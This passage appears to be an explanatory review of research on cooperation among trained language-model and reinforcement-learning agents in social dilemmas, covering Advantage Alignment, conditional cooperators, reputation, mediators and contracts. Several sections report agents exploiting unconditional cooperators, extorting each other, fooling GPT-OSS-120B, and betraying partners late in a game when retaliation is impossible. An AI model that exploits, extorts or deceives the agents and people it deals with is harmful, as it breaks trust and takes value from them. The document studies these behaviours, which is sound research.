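The table shows the average points per round in Trust-and-Split for six pairings of the trained Qwen agents.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards | Summed rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed rewards | Own payoff | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
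| Advantage Alignment | Own payoff | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

An agent trained with Advantage Alignment gives up little to a greedy partner, and two such agents do far better together than two greedy agents do. In one game, the agent responded to a greedy proposal by asking for everything itself, and went back to sharing two rounds later, once its partner had gone back to sharing.

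These averages include two failed training runs, out of eight, that ended in greedy play. If those two agents behaved exactly like the ones trained on their own payoff, the other six averaged about 46 points with their own kind and about 43 against the summed-reward agents, which averaged about 44. The exploitation of cooperators in the last row may therefore come entirely from the failed runs.

In Split No-Comm, the agents averaged 109.8 points when paired with each other, compared with 82.5 for greedy pairs. Against a program that always asks for everything, the agents got 82.0 points to its 86.5, while a program that always cooperates got 68.3 to the greedy program's 141.7. The agents also took advantage of the cooperative program, getting 134 points to its 102.7. The failed runs explain only part of this gap, because the same calculation without them gives about 131 to 114.

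Without the added term (β = 0), agents earned 1 point per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma instead of 2.96. Variety among training partners also mattered. In about half of the training games, an agent played an older version of itself. Without those games, it became greedy in Split No-Comm. Instructing the original model to play tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

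A developer who cares only about points has reason to choose the reciprocating agent once enough of the population reciprocates. In a population of only greedy agents and agents trained with Advantage Alignment, the reciprocators do better once they make up about 10 percent, by the averages in the table. If summed-reward agents fill the rest of the population instead, a greedy newcomer does better than a reciprocator until reciprocators make up about a third, because greedy agents gain so much from unconditional cooperators. The simulated populations of guilt-prone agents had a similar weakness, since unconditional cooperators spread among them and allowed defectors to invade.

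### A new opponent that learns

Testing against a fixed greedy partner may miss a weakness that a learning agent would find. Piche and colleagues therefore froze their Advantage Alignment agents and trained new agents to maximize their own payoff against them. The same procedure had produced the agent that exploited GPT-OSS-120B. On average over eight runs, the new agents could not outperform the frozen agents and learned to cooperate.

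This is stronger evidence than the table, because the opponent could search for a weakness to exploit. But the newcomers used only one learning algorithm in one game. In principle, a learner could discover that nobody can punish a betrayal in the tenth round. That betrayal is worth only 5 or 10 points in Trust-and-Split, so a learner has little incentive to look for it. In a game with larger rewards at the end, an opponent might wait until then to betray, as the patient deviator did in Diplomacy.

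Training an agent with Advantage Alignment requires its partner's advantages, and therefore its partner's rewards. Once trained, the agent needs neither and acts on what it can observe in the game. A developer can get the rewards needed for training by having the agent play copies of itself, but could not easily continue training it against another company's agents.

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta et al., 2026) avoids the requirement by having an agent estimate its partner's payoff with its own value function, swapping the two players' actions. To do this, the agent learns to predict how its partner will respond to each action. If it expects its partner to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is worth 3 to the agent and an estimated 3 to its partner, while defecting is worth 5 to the agent and an estimated 0 to its partner.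 An agent that adds its partner's payoff to its own cooperates, and one that subtracts it defects. Morri and colleagues train both policies and switch between them according to the partner's conduct. A frozen agent of this kind induced cooperation in ordinary learners that would otherwise have defected. The method assumes that both players have the same actions and similar incentives, and so far it handles only two players.

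### Earlier conditional cooperators

The idea of an agent that teaches its partner to cooperate is older than its use in language models. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) adapts tit-for-tat to games in which no single move counts as cooperating or defecting.

1. Two copies of an agent train on the sum of their rewards, which gives a cooperative policy. Two more train on their own rewards, which gives a selfish one.
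2. During play, the agent starts with the cooperative policy. Whenever its partner departs from that policy, the agent simulates the rest of the game to estimate how much the partner gained.
3. When the total gain passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy for long enough to cost the partner more than it gained. It then returns to cooperation.

The tests used Coins, a game in which a player earns 1 point for any coin it picks up, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin is in that player's colour. Against a selfish agent, an unconditional cooperator earned 58 points less than a second selfish agent would have, while the conditional cooperator earned only 16 less. A partner earned 33 more points by cooperating with the conditional cooperator than by behaving selfishly, but 41 fewer by cooperating with the unconditional one.

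Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained a new selfish learner against each fixed agent. These learners learned to exploit the unconditional cooperator and to cooperate with the conditional one. Years later, Piche and colleagues found the same pattern with language models in games with conversation and private information.

The older method switches between two policies by an explicit rule, so a designer can state exactly when the agent will retaliate. A language model trained with Advantage Alignment has a single policy, so the designer has to infer from its behaviour when it will retaliate. But the model doesn't need to simulate the game at every step.

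### A preference or a strategy

An agent trained on the sum of rewards clearly has a social preference, but Advantage Alignment is harder to classify. Its credit formula looks like a social preference whose weight on the partner's payoff rises after good rounds and turns negative after bad ones. But the formula's purpose is to raise the agent's own return, and an agent pursuing that goal would stop being generous whenever generosity no longer raised its return.

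A partner that never retaliates helps distinguish an agent that values fair treatment, which would not exploit it, from a pure strategist, which would take everything. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Advantage Alignment agents mostly cooperated with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would have earned them 5 points a round instead of 3. In Split No-Comm, they took more than their share. Neither result settles whether the agents value fairness. They trained against versions of themselves, which retaliate, so they may have cooperated with the program only because they had never learned that some partners never retaliate.

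*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) gives further reason to think that reciprocity can be purely strategic. Its agents, small networks with memory of the whole game, learned to cooperate with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma while training only on their own payoffs, with no term added to the reward. Each played half of its 100-round games against another learner and half against simple programs with randomly chosen strategies, without being told which kind of partner it had. When agents trained only against another learner, or were told their partner's identity, they ended in mutual defection.

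Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation as a result of mutual extortion. An agent that faces many kinds of partner learns to work out its partner's strategy and adapt to it during the game. This leaves it open to extortion, because a partner can reward it just enough to keep it cooperating while taking the larger share. When two agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation. Weis and colleagues tested the steps separately, for instance by training an agent against a frozen adaptable one and finding that the agent in training learned to extort the other.

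This complicates the finding that ordinary training makes agents greedy. In Piche and colleagues' experiments, adding older versions of an agent as partners did not help unless the Advantage Alignment term was present. Older versions of one model may be too similar for the agent to need to work out whom it is playing. Nobody has yet shown that a broader mix of partners would be enough for language models.

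For a designer who wants agreements kept, the distinction matters most when retaliation is impossible, because none of these methods adds a penalty for breaking an agreement.

### One meeting and no record

In the first round, the sum *H* has no terms, so the credit equals the agent's own advantage. In a one-round game, Advantage Alignment is therefore the same as ordinary training, and the agent learns to defect.

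An agent trained on long games has the opposite problem if it then meets a series of strangers, because it opens by cooperating. Against a constant defector over ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, tit-for-tat loses only the first round and earns 9 points. If it instead meets ten defectors once each, it earns nothing, and each of them gets 5.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four social dilemmas and told them to maximise their own points. In one-shot games, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. Cooperation rose considerably when the game was repeated with the same partner, but fell again when partners changed every round and a model could see only its new partner's record. The models were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. A reputation system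 depends on agents rewarding good conduct towards others, and these models did not do so reliably.

### Actions the agent cannot see

Trust-and-Split reveals both hands and both proposals after each round. Without that, a player would struggle to tell a lie from bad luck. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, proposed an agent that ignores its partner's actions and watches only its own rewards. It cooperates while its average reward stays above

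*T* = (1 − α) · *c* + α · *e*

where *c* is the average it would get if both cooperated, *e* is what it would get if its partner exploited it, and α sets how lenient it is. If *c* is 3, *e* is 1 and α is 0.1, the agent cooperates as long as it averages more than 2.8.

Watching rewards worked in a game where two fishers on opposite sides of a lake cannot see each other's catch, and in a version of the video game Pong where a player who scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 2. Peysakhovich and Lerer then made the harm in Pong unpredictable. When one player scored, the other lost 20 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise, so the average loss stayed the same. Over 1,000 steps, the agent that watched its rewards responded to exploitation too late, and its partner did better by exploiting it than by cooperating. Cooperation was still the better choice against a version of tit-for-tat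 that judges actions by their expected effects, but that agent has to see its partner's actions.

### Retaliation in a group

Withdrawing cooperation hurts only the offender in a two-player game, but in a larger group it also hurts everyone who behaved well. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each copy received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to put into a pool, which grew by 60 percent before its members shared it equally. If all seven use one pool and a member withholds 20 tokens to punish a free-rider, the free-rider loses about 4.6 tokens, and so does each of the five other contributors.

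Advantage Alignment has the same difficulty. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula for more than two agents, which multiplies each of the other agents' advantages by the same record *H* and adds the results. One agent's bad behaviour can therefore make the added term work against all the others. The method can still work in some groups. Duque and colleagues trained agents for a seven-player version of Harvest and tested groups of five against two exploiters. On a scale where random play scores 0, their best agent averaged 1.63 and the best alternative averaged 0.94.

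Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave agents a more precise way to punish and reward each other. Agents could join a pool whose members could spend one token to take three from another member or to give that member one. The four conventional models nearly always cooperated. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, and none of the four ever gave five or fewer. Two of OpenAI's early reasoning models contributed much less. o1-mini averaged 5.4 tokens and gave five or fewer 69 percent of the time, while o1-preview averaged 9.2 and did so 51 percent of the time. The paper's title attributes this to reasoning, but the pattern was uneven, since o3-mini at medium effort averaged 11.1 tokens and never gave five or fewer.

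Tewolde and colleagues' results also suggest that reasoning is not the only cause, because their newer models defected in one-shot games whether or not they used reasoning. However, Tewolde and colleagues told the models to maximise their points, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not give theirs a goal. A model told to maximise its points may defect because it is following that instruction.

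### Changing the game instead of the agent

Tewolde and colleagues argue that training models to cooperate depends on developers being willing to do it, and that the cooperation may not survive pressure to score well. They compared ways of changing the game so that selfish agents have a reason to cooperate. In one, players can let a mediator act for them under a published plan. If the plan is to cooperate when both players delegate and defect when only one does, a selfish player in the Prisoner's Dilemma never does worse by delegating. In another, players agree on payments that depend on each player's actions, much like the contracts of Christoffersen and colleagues. The models themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

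The scores in the table run from 0, the payoff if all players defect, to 1, the payoff if all cooperate. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most.

| Change to the game | Average score | After switching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Same partner for repeated rounds | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners with a visible record | 0.32 | – |
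| New partners, with their past partners' records too | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Competition eliminated the little cooperation there was in the unchanged games, but strengthened cooperation when the games were repeated or had mediators or contracts. This fits the payoffs in Trust-and-Split, where reciprocating agents can outscore greedy ones once enough partners reciprocate.

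Mediators and contracts work even in a single encounter, where learned reciprocity fails. However, someone must carry out the mediator's plan or collect the contract's payments, and a contract can cover only actions that others can verify. Tewolde and colleagues did not test specially trained models, so it remains unknown whether an opportunist like the one that fooled GPT-OSS-120B could persuade its partners to accept a bad contract.
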